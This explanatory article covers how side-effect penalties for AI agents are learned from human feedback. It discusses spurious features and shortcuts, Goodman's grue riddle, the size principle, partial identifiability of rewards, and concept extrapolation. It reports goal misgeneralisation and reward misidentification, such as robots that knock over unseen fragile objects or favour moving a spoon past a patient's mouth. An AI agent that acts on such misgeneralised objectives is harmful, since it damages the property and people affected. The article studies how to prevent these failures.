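# Spurious features and abstraction in learned side-effect penalties

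## How a side-effect penalty is learned from examples

A side effect is an unwanted change that an artificial agent makes to its surroundings and that is not part of its task. A side-effect penalty is a term that designers add to the agent's objective to discourage such changes. Designers can write the penalty by hand or learn it from human feedback, demonstrations or penalty signals. A learned penalty also has to work for objects that did not appear in training. Whether it works for them depends on which property of the training examples the fitted function tracks, and a few examples are usually consistent with several properties.

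The usual example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even when it is working as designed, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also cause other harm, such as shorting a socket or damaging a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such side effect in advance.

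Naming one harm and penalising it does help somewhat. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant favours that can hurt an absent team, and an explicit penalty cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. Someone had to know beforehand which harm to name, though. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning the penalty across many tasks instead, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both leave the furniture standing. (Designed impact measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, need no examples at all.)

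### States, actions, rewards and penalties

The standard model of an agent is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by four parts. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, whether it holds the box, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* a is something the agent can do in that state, such as step to the left. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a *reward* function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A *policy* picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ below 1.

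A *penalty* is a second number, R_N(s, a), which is zero for harmless actions and grows with the damage. The simplest way to use it is to subtract it, multiplied by a weight, from the task reward. Choosing the weight requires deciding, for example, how many minutes of delay are as bad as the cost of cleaning a rug.

### Collect feedback, fit a model, replan

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) presents a full procedure for an agent that has a good model of its task but no knowledge of its side effects. The procedure covers only harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic, immediately follow an action, and do not stop the agent from finishing its task.

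The agent first collects feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several forms of feedback, which produce quite different training data. When the feedback didn't include an exact penalty, they recorded a fixed value k, the largest penalty in the problem.

| Feedback | What happens | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent asks about random state-action pairs | The exact penalty |
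| Strict approval | A person rejects every action with a side effect | k if rejected, otherwise 0 |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severe side effects | k if rejected, otherwise 0, so mild harm counts as none |
| Corrections | A person watches the agent and steps in with an acceptable action | k for every other action in that state; 0 for actions the person lets pass |
| Demonstration mismatch | A person performs the whole task | k where the agent's own policy differs, 0 where it agrees |
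| Exploration | The agent tries random actions with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, for instance in a simulator | The penalty signal it receives |

Some of these labels are wrong because of how they are produced. A correction marks every alternative as harmful, including harmless ones, and a demonstrator who goes left around a table makes going right look harmful. The later paper *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose the feedback format as it learns.

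The next step is to train a model that predicts the penalty in states the feedback didn't cover. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by their feature values. They searched at random over the forest's settings and kept those with the lowest mean squared error in three-fold cross-validation. This step determines which properties the penalty depends on, and the forest is trained only on features and numbers, without the person's reasons.

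Finally the agent replans, with the task first and the penalty second. It computes how well it could do on the task alone, and the designer allows it to fall short of that by a fixed amount, the *slack* δ. Let Q(s, a) be the expected task reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent keeps the actions that satisfy

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum runs over all available actions a′, and from these it chooses so as to minimise the predicted penalty. The factor (1 − γ) spreads the allowance over time: a loss of (1 − γ)δ at every step, discounted by γ per step, adds up to δ. This ordering removes the need for an exchange rate, because the slack is in the units of the task.

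The procedure sets the slack by solving the task twice, once with all actions allowed and once with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference. Ignoring discounting, if the fastest route takes 20 seconds and the fastest route that spares the vase takes 24, the slack is 4 seconds. If no harmless route exists, the user has to choose a value. The calculation requires knowing which actions do harm, so with a learned penalty, its accuracy is limited by how well the penalty was learned. In their overview of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar call the approach unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects.

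### The box-pushing and driving experiments

The 2022 study tested the procedure in two simulated domains, each with five instances on 15×15 grids. In box-pushing, the agent has to push a box to a goal quickly, but doing so damages some surfaces, as it would a rug. The penalty is 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another and 0 elsewhere. In driving, each step has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, but driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near.

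Where the agent could avoid all harm, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval reduced the penalty substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it carries no information about mild harm. Demonstration mismatch did better than learning nothing, but it did not always minimise the damage, even with a larger budget, because it yields few negative examples and none for states outside the demonstrations. In box-pushing problems where every route did some harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost. Strict approval did less well there because its labels do not distinguish a penalty of 5 from a penalty of 10.

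So the method works when it is given the right features. A *property* is anything true or false of an object or situation, and a *feature* is a property, or a measurement of one, as the learner's input encodes it. In box-pushing, the full state consists of the agent's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it, but the forest received only the pushing and surface features. In driving, it received speed, puddle and pedestrian, again without coordinates. The box-pushing grid has 225 cells, but the forest could distinguish only six combinations of pushing (yes or no) and surface (three types). It therefore could not learn a rule such as "pushing is bad in the north-east corner", even if that rule would have fitted the feedback well.

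The designers had therefore chosen which property the penalty could track before any learning began. That choice is sensible for a study of feedback formats, and it helps a penalty transfer to a new floor plan. But the results don't show whether the forest would have relied on surface type if location had also been a feature. Anand and Saisubramanian made the same choice in a vase domain, where the training features are the presence of a vase and the presence of carpet, but not the coordinates.

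The 2022 study also tried withholding features that matter. Without surface type, the forest's only input was whether the agent was pushing the box, so identical inputs had penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The regression could do little more than predict an intermediate penalty for all pushing, on the rug or off it. Learning suffered in box-pushing, and also in driving without the features for puddles and pedestrians. A designer who knows the reason for every objection can avoid including too few features or too many. For a household robot with a camera, or with a long list of attributes for each object, nobody has selected the relevant features in advance.

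### Three things on the hall table

Suppose a person trains such a robot at home and gives it four labels. The penalty is 10 for knocking over any of three things on the hall table and 0 for knocking a rubber ball across the floor.

| Object | Fragile | Owner | Colour | Place | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | yes | Ana | blue | hall table | 10 |
| Cup | yes | Ana | blue | hall table | 10 |
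| Bowl | yes | Ana | blue | hall table | 10 |
| Rubber ball | no | nobody | red | floor | 0 |

Suppose the person objects because the things break. Fragility is then the *intended property*, the property that makes the person object. Blueness, a place on the hall table and Ana's ownership are *spurious features* because they occur alongside fragility in the training examples but are not why the person objects. The table of examples doesn't show which features are spurious. In another household, the same four labels could come from someone who minds only about Ana's belongings, and fragility would then be spurious.

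*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) formalises this. Each input consists of causal features and an attribute that correlates with the label in training but is not causally related to the task. The examples fall into groups, one for each pairing of label and attribute value. A model can have a low average error but a high error on one group, which reveals its reliance on the attribute. With colour as the attribute, the hall table has three examples that are blue and penalised and one that is red and unpenalised. The other two groups, red things that cost 10 and blue things that cost 0, are empty, so the model's error on them cannot be measured.

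A *shortcut* is a rule based on a spurious feature that works on the training data and fails when the correlation breaks. For example, the rule "give anything blue a penalty of 10" reproduces all four labels. In the kitchen, this rule gives a clear wine glass no penalty, so the robot may go straight through it. It also gives a blue cushion a penalty of 10, so the robot uses its slack on a detour. Breaking the glass is the worse mistake, and replanning makes it more likely because the planner looks for routes with a low predicted penalty and treats an overlooked fragile object as open floor.

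In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a very simple example of a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned to use location. More test images with the original layout would not have exposed the problem, just as the household would learn nothing about its robot from a fourth blue, fragile thing of Ana's on the hall table.

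*Causal confusion* is a learner's reliance on features that correlate with the labels but do not cause them. The term goes back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. If its input image includes the dashboard, the network learns to brake when the brake light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked. The extra input made the result worse, which is a reason to take seriously the 2022 side-effect study's gain from leaving location out.

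### Why evidence about rewards and goals bears on penalties

Most experiments on this question concern learned rewards or goals, and few concern side-effect penalties. The results on rewards carry over to penalties fairly directly, because a penalty is a reward with its sign reversed, people fit both from the same sorts of feedback, and an agent then optimises against the fitted function. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats "reward confusion" as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning, and that description doesn't depend on the sign.

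Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a learned reward can fit preference data well and still produce a poor policy. They trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot runs. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of the test pairs correctly, but a policy optimised on it succeeded in only 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for one optimised on the true reward. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward tracked the signed difference between their positions instead of the distance. It therefore favoured moving the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

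Such failures are probably less severe with a learned penalty. An agent that pursues a wrong reward can abandon its task altogether, whereas the task-first scheme limits the effect of a wrong penalty to the slack. But the fitting step is similar in both cases, because several features explain the labels and the learner ends up relying on one of them.

Evidence about goals is less direct, because the agent learns a policy directly and there is no separate function to inspect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. As in the hall table example, two properties always occurred together in training and the test separated them, but the experiment measured what agents seek, not what they avoid.

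In one environment of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a battery is gone and a train is running. The algorithm inferred both that the resident, Alice, wants the train to run and that she does not want batteries, because the evidence barely distinguishes between the two preferences. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) taught a simulated robot arm to keep away from a laptop that had a harmless cup beside it, using corrections they generated themselves as movements of the arm away from the laptop. All the models they compared put the high cost near where the laptop and the cup had stood at the start, and none learned a cost attached to the laptop itself.

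## Working out what the examples leave undecided

Before choosing a learner or collecting more feedback, a designer can work out on paper how much the existing labels settle. In the hall-table example, the designer draws a grid with a column for each property that might matter (fragile, Ana's, blue, on the hall table) and a row for each object, then fills in yes or no. A *candidate property* is one that holds for everything the person has penalised so far and for nothing they have let pass. The designer finds the candidates by crossing out any column that has a "no" beside a penalised object or a "yes" beside an unpenalised one. Here, all four columns remain.

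### Counting the penalties that fit

Four yes-or-no properties make 2^4 = 16 types of object. The vase, the cup and the bowl all belong to one type (yes to everything) and the rubber ball belongs to another (no to everything), so 14 types have no label. If each type has a penalty of either 0 or 10, there are 2^14 = 16,384 ways to fill in the missing penalties, and all of them reproduce the person's labels exactly. If a type can also have a penalty of 5, as one surface did in the box-pushing experiment, there are 3^14 ways, or nearly 4.8 million.

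Most of these penalties are too odd for anyone to propose, so it's natural to consider only simple rules. One simple family consists of rules that require one or more of the four properties, such as "fragile" or "fragile and blue". All 15 rules in this family fit the examples.

A weighted sum of the properties, which is what linear regression would fit, doesn't help either. If an object with none of the properties carries no penalty, the labels fix only the total of the four weights, which must be 10. A weight of 10 on fragility fits, but so does 2.5 on each property, and so does 20 on blueness with −10 on fragility, which would reward the robot for breaking a clear glass. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a similar situation in general terms. When the observed cases differ only along some directions, the data identify the part of a concept that lies along those directions, up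 to shifts and linear changes of scale, but may not determine the rest. The objects on the hall table differ along only one direction, from having none of the four properties to having all of them.

A fourth blue, fragile thing of Ana's on the hall table is not a new type of object, so the count stays at 16,384. A label for a new type halves it. Within the family of 15 rules, a single label can rule out far more than half. If the person penalises knocking over a clear wine glass in the kitchen that isn't Ana's, only "fragile" survives, because the rule cannot require properties that a penalised object lacks.

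Unpenalised examples, by contrast, show which properties are not enough for a penalty. Suppose the robot knocks Ana's blue plastic lunchbox off the hall table and nobody minds. That eliminates the seven rules that leave out fragility, and eight remain. The rubber ball has none of the four properties, so it eliminates none of the 15 rules and excludes only a rule that penalises everything. An unpenalised example is therefore most informative when it closely resembles the penalised ones. In *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) start from the robust finding that negative observations such as these make people less willing to generalize, and study exceptions that depend on how people think the examples were chosen.

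### Objections made for different reasons

Suppose the person penalises knocking over the household's own wine glass, because it would break, and a library paperback, because it is borrowed. The correct rule is "fragile *or* borrowed", since no rule that requires fragility, borrowing or both covers the two objects. The crossing-out procedure deletes both columns, because the paperback isn't fragile and the glass isn't borrowed. An empty list of candidates is therefore a useful warning that the person may have more than one reason, a column may be missing, or a label may be wrong. It is worse if an accidental column survives. If both objects stood on the kitchen counter, "on the kitchen counter" would be the only candidate left.

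Rudolf Carnap tried to recover properties from judgements of similarity by grouping items that are all similar to one another. Nelson Goodman described two related difficulties with this method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates with coloured bars. If green appears only on bars that also have black, the method never recovers green. Goodman called this "constant companionship", and fragility and blueness on the hall table pose the same problem. He called the second difficulty "imperfect community". If one bar is green and black, another black and red, and a third green and red, the method groups all three because every pair shares a colour, although no colour is common to them all. Penalised objects can likewise all resemble one another without there being a single reason for the penalties.

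If rules can use "or", a long enough rule can fit any consistent set of labels just by listing objects ("this vase, or this cup, or this bowl"), but it predicts nothing about other objects. The designer has to limit the number of alternatives or score a rule lower for each one, but can't tell from the labels how many reasons the person has.

### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

All the counts above assume four particular columns. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows that the examples alone cannot justify that choice. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing *grue* if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the color of any emerald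 first examined after t.

We can easily build such a property for the robot. "Fragile if it was in the house on the day of training, otherwise Ana's" fits all four labels, but it gives no penalty to a wine glass that someone buys next week and a penalty of 10 to Ana's new pillow. Every object that matters for testing a learned penalty is new in this sense, so for any penalty that works, there is another that matches it on all the training objects and differs on all the others.

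Goodman argued that such properties can't be dismissed as contrived just because their definitions mention a date, since whether a definition mentions a date depends on the language. The counterpart of grue is *bleen*, with blue before t and green afterwards. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two languages are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of definitions can separate good properties from bad ones.

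Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so the hypothesis with the better-established word overrides the other. Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argues that this is inadequate too. Even if it succeeds with grue, it offers little help with the hall table, because "fragile" and "blue" are both ordinary words with long histories. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither overrides the other, Goodman classed both as nonprojectible, meaning that the evidence doesn't justify extending either to new cases.

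A designer's choice of input features determines which distinctions a learned penalty can express. The 2022 box-pushing study made such a choice when it left out the coordinates, and more labels could not have replaced that choice. *Concept Modulation Models* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that two models that agree on all the observed attributes need not agree on unseen ones unless structural assumptions tie the unseen attributes to the observed ones.

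### The size principle

In a Bayesian account of generalization from cognitive psychology, each candidate h is a set of objects, and the learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate. After seeing examples, the learner multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of seeing those examples if h were the true rule. To judge a new object, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that include it.

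The likelihood depends on how the examples arise. Under *strong sampling*, someone picks examples at random from the objects that the true rule covers. If the rule covers |h| objects, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples have probability 1/|h|^n. Among the rules that fit, each example therefore favors those that cover fewer objects, which is called the *size principle*. Under *weak sampling*, the objects appear without regard to the rule, and the person only labels them. Every rule that fits then has the same likelihood, so the examples don't change the relative probabilities of those rules.

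Suppose the house contains 30 fragile objects, 20 of Ana's, 10 blue ones and 5 on the hall table, and the four candidates have equal priors. The vase, the cup and the bowl then give these results under strong sampling, with weights relative to fragility. (The calculation leaves out the ball, which fits all four candidates.)

| Candidate | Objects covered | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
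| Fragile | 30 | (30/30)³ = 1 | 0.4% |
| Ana's | 20 | (30/20)³ = 3.375 | 1.4% |
| Blue | 10 | (30/10)³ = 27 | 10.9% |
| On the hall table | 5 | (30/5)³ = 216 | 87.3% |

The clear wine glass in the kitchen falls under fragility alone, so its expected penalty is about 0.04. "On the hall table" had a probability of 52% after the vase example, and two more examples of the same type raised it to 87%. Those two examples didn't change the number of penalties that fit, but they made the learner more confident in a shortcut. For fragility to be more probable than the hall table, its prior would have to be more than 216 times as large.

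The reasoning is sound if the person drew the examples from everything they object to breaking. With 30 fragile things around the house, it would be a coincidence for all three examples to come from one table. If the person stood in the hall and gathered the examples there, that is what we would expect. Suppose the other two things on the table are a key ring and a phone charger, neither of them fragile, blue or Ana's. Then fragility, blueness and Ana's ownership each cover three of the objects the person could have picked, while "on the hall table" covers five. With the same labels but this different assumption about where the examples came from, the same calculation gives "on the hall table" a probability of about 7% and each of the others about 31%.

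Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, propose and test a Bayesian model for cases like this, where selection has kept potentially relevant data out of the sample. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit, but not consistently.

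The sampling assumption also affects how strongly varied examples support a generalization. People generalize a property more readily from diverse examples than from similar ones, but *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) shows that this depends on believing that someone helpful chose the examples. A designer should therefore record how each label arose. Assuming strong sampling is reasonable when a person picks objects to illustrate a rule, and weak sampling when the agent asks about random cases. The calculation shows what the examples would justify, although a random forest or neural network doesn't perform it and a network's choice among candidates depends on other things.

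### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

A label for a clear wine glass would settle whether fragility or blueness matters, but more data can't resolve every ambiguity. A reward is *partially identifiable* if several reward functions fit even an infinite amount of data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions can't be distinguished using each common source of data. They treat a data source as a function f from rewards to data, so no amount of data from f can separate R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). They treat the use of the reward as another function g, and the ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

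*Potential shaping* is a harmless case for an agent that only has to choose the best policy, because it never changes which policies are optimal. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ignoring discounting, shaping might add 3 to the penalty whenever the robot lifts a vase and subtract 3 when it puts the vase down. These changes cancel along any route that ends with the vase back on a surface.

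Events that cannot happen in the training environment are a bigger problem for unfamiliar objects. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations do not constrain the reward of unreachable transitions at all, and neither do comparisons between whole runs that begin at the normal starting point. If every fragile thing in the training house is blue, no amount of such data from that house can separate fragility from blueness. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that, for continuous states and actions, demonstrations determine a reward only up to potential shaping and changes to events that never occur. When the robot moves to a house with clear glasses, the penalty depends on the learner's inductive biases.

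Different data can resolve this kind of ambiguity. According to Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between short fragments that may start in any state leave only physically impossible transitions undecided. A simulator that can place a clear glass in front of the robot therefore reveals more than observing the same house for longer. They also suggest combining data from several environments, since most data sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

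Chance outcomes create another ambiguity, which matters particularly for fragility. Suppose a cup that falls on carpet breaks one time in ten. One penalty is 10 if the cup breaks, and another is 1 for every fall. The expected penalty on carpet is 1 either way, so a person who acts on expected penalties behaves the same under both, and demonstrations can't show which is right. On a tiled floor, where the cup breaks nine times in ten, the expected penalties are 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the training data have this ambiguity, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's dynamics differ. The format of the feedback matters here, because a person who compares recordings of two falls, one that breaks the cup and one that leaves it intact, does reveal which penalty is right.

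These theorems assume infinite data and a person who behaves exactly as the learner's model assumes, so in practice the ambiguity is larger. But the designer doesn't have to resolve ambiguity that is harmless. If the fragile objects in the robot's future workplace are exactly the ones Ana owns, it doesn't matter whether the penalty tracks fragility or Ana's ownership.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and their collaborators propose that the learner should generate the rival interpretations itself. The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that nearly all human concepts, apart from mathematical ones, are bundles of correlated features. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart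 it. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The primer calls this loss of correlation *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

Armstrong described the procedure in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In one example, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the system is given images in which face and word disagree, it should produce two classifiers, one based on the face and one on the word, and then either ask which is right or act cautiously with respect to both.

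Unlabelled data are important here because they show which features can occur separately. In another of Armstrong's examples, the training images have a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits are the useful features to separate. A household robot could do something similar by looking around before it asks anything. If it finds only six of the 14 unlabelled types in the house, it has 2^6 = 64 distinct penalties to choose between for the objects there, instead of 16,384.

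To make an agent act cautiously, Armstrong suggests combining the rival rewards with diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms, so that a plan scores badly if it is terrible on any one of them. A simple counterpart for penalties is to penalise an object if any candidate penalty would. With the four hall-table properties, this rule penalises 15 of the 16 types of object, and the robot would use its slack to avoid nearly everything in the house.

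Filan raised a deeper objection based on the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, which reaches a new value every day. When the chain grows, a preference for a high bank balance could continue or reverse, and no compromise exists between these opposites. Armstrong replied that conservative mixing was only a placeholder, that a real reversal would leave traces in behaviour, and that people would reject such reversals if asked. When Filan pressed him on how a program would represent this, Armstrong compared the problem to empirical induction and appealed to a prior based on simplicity and on what human values are generally like.

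That answer returns to grue and entrenchment, and it partly solves the problem. People seldom object to damage because a thing is blue, so a prior of this kind would count against blueness and perhaps against the hall table. It wouldn't decide between fragility and Ana's ownership, because both are common reasons to object.

The proposal still needs someone to choose between such candidates. Armstrong called asking a human a practical stopgap for current systems, and said in the AXRP interview that getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is a bigger difficulty. Asking seems adequate for a household penalty with a few nameable properties, since a question about a clear glass can distinguish fragility from blueness. Asking becomes harder if the candidates are patterns inside a network that nobody can describe to the person.

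### How many examples a known set of kinds requires

If the designer already knew how to sort objects into the right groups, the examples would only have to supply a penalty for each group. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about a setting of this form. They assume a known partition of outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and statistically independent rewards in different cells. To keep a highly capable agent above a safety threshold V†, the reward it optimises must then carry at least

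(1/p) × D(V† ‖ b)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable cell, that is, the average chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring about an outcome in it. The baseline b is the value an agent achieves by optimising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities, and it grows as the threshold rises above the baseline.

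With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in ten, the reward needs at least 23 bits, and if p is one in a million, it needs about 2.3 million. Each answer to a fixed yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so at least that many answers are needed. Marklund and colleagues consider the second situation, in which agents face enormous numbers of possible outcomes, each rarely attainable. A household robot can knock over almost any cup, so p is close to 1 and the bound is about three answers. The bound holds but has no practical use, since a lower bound doesn't show how many examples are enough.

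For side-effect penalties, the theorem's assumptions are more informative than its formula. Suppose each cell is a *kind*, meaning a class of objects that share the intended property, such as breakable tableware. One correct label then settles the penalty for every member of that kind, including members the robot has never seen, but labels for one kind give no information about another. The hall-table problem has to be solved before the theorem can be applied this way, because the four labels don't show whether to sort the household's things by fragility, owner, colour or place. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work, and suggest that an agent could keep updating its objective as it acts, partly by asking the designer about outcomes it is uncertain about.

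## Predicting which property the learner will pick

The labels from the hall table fit at least 15 simple rules, but a trained model gives each object in the house a single number. Where the labels don't settle that number, it depends on how the learner's input encodes each property, where its weights start, and how training changes them. A designer can calculate the outcome by hand for a small linear model, but for neural networks researchers have found only tendencies, mostly in image classifiers and maze-running agents.

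### The smallest weights that fit

If the weighted sum uses an input of 1 for each property an object has and 0 for each it lacks, the four weights must add up to 10. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts here with every weight at zero and repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. Because the four inputs are equal, the weights grow together and stop at 2.5 each. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit.

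Now the robot encounters a green wine glass in the kitchen, and the glass isn't Ana's. It has one of the four properties, so the model assigns it a penalty of 2.5, where the person meant 10. A blue cushion on the sofa also gets a penalty of 2.5. In effect, the model has spread the penalty evenly over the candidate properties instead of picking one.

Suppose instead that blueness is encoded as 3, perhaps because the designer measured colour on a different scale. Each training step then changes the blue weight three times as much as the others, and the model multiplies that weight by 3 again when it predicts. Training ends with a weight of 2.5 on blueness and 0.83 on each of the other properties. Blueness accounts for 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 of the 10 points, and the penalty for the glass is only 0.83. A property's share of the penalty grows with the square of its encoding strength.

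Other learners fill the gap differently:

| Learner | Green glass | Blue cushion |
|---|---|---|
| What the person meant | 10 | 0 |
| Smallest squared weights, equal encoding | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Smallest squared weights, blue encoded as 3 | 0.83 | 7.5 |
| Smallest absolute weights, blue encoded as 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Random forest, one column per property | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Random forest, three columns for blue | 1.67 | 5 |

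The forest figures assume that every tree is trained on both kinds of label and breaks ties at random. One column is enough to separate the vase from the ball, so a quarter of the trees split on fragility and predict a penalty of 10 for the glass, while the rest predict no penalty. Repeating a column makes the trees more likely to split on it, but rescaling it has no effect.

If the learner's input is a table of attributes, a designer can give every column the same scale. This brings the penalty for the glass back to 2.5, which is still only a quarter of the correct value. The designer can't do the same with camera images, because they have no fragility column to rescale.

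### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a network might rely on a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature alone gives the right label. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature, for instance because it has a large scale, occurs in many parts of the input or needs little processing.

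"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" built artificial datasets from two hidden features, one of which gave the right label 90% of the time, and compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier. When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available, meaning easier to extract from the input. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that feature even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

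Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments. This is consistent with the calculation above, because Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in which the two features sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could estimate a weight for each and compensate for the scale. It could not do this with the properties on the hall table, which never disagree. Networks with a standard nonlinear unit, the ReLU, stayed biased even with that much data. Hermann and colleagues also prove that an approximation of a two-layer ReLU network is always more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive features.

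In images, size makes a feature more available. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a common image network relied on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Networks telling water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds did better when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

All four properties in the hall-table example predict the labels perfectly, so they differ only in availability, meaning how easily the network can extract them from its input. In a camera image, a few pixel values show that an object is blue, and the table fills much of the picture around each object. Fragility is harder to extract because glass and clear plastic look alike, and Ana's ownership may not be visible at all. A network trained on such images would therefore probably rely on the table or the colour.

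A counterexample may also take a long time to affect what the network learns. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study this with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network by a linear model with fixed features. The kernel splits the labels into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. The remaining error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Patterns that most examples share have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

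Suppose the hall table example keeps blueness encoded as 3 but adds one label, a penalty of 10 for the green glass. The smallest weights that fit are now 10 on fragility and zero on everything else, which is the right rule. But the two eigenvalues are about 36 and 0.9, so the model learns what the blue objects have in common roughly 40 times as fast as it learns the rest. By the time it fits the vase, the cup and the bowl well, it still predicts a penalty of only about 0.9 for the glass.

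Longer training fixes that case, but not all cases. Lim and colleagues show that when examples vary within their groups, even the best linear fit gives more weight to the larger groups. For four groups whose centres lie at right angles to each other, at distance 1 from the origin, with a variance of 0.25 within each group, their formula gives a weight of 0.66 to a group with 47.5% of the data and 0.09 to a group with 2.5%. Without any variance, both would get 1. A few fragile things that aren't blue, among hundreds that are, could have a similarly small influence.

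### Colour, shape and the random seed

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked the way. This result suggests, but doesn't establish, that such agents generalise by colour.

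Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and gave a different explanation. They noticed that when the original software shrank the image for the agent, lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and most of 100 new agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes.

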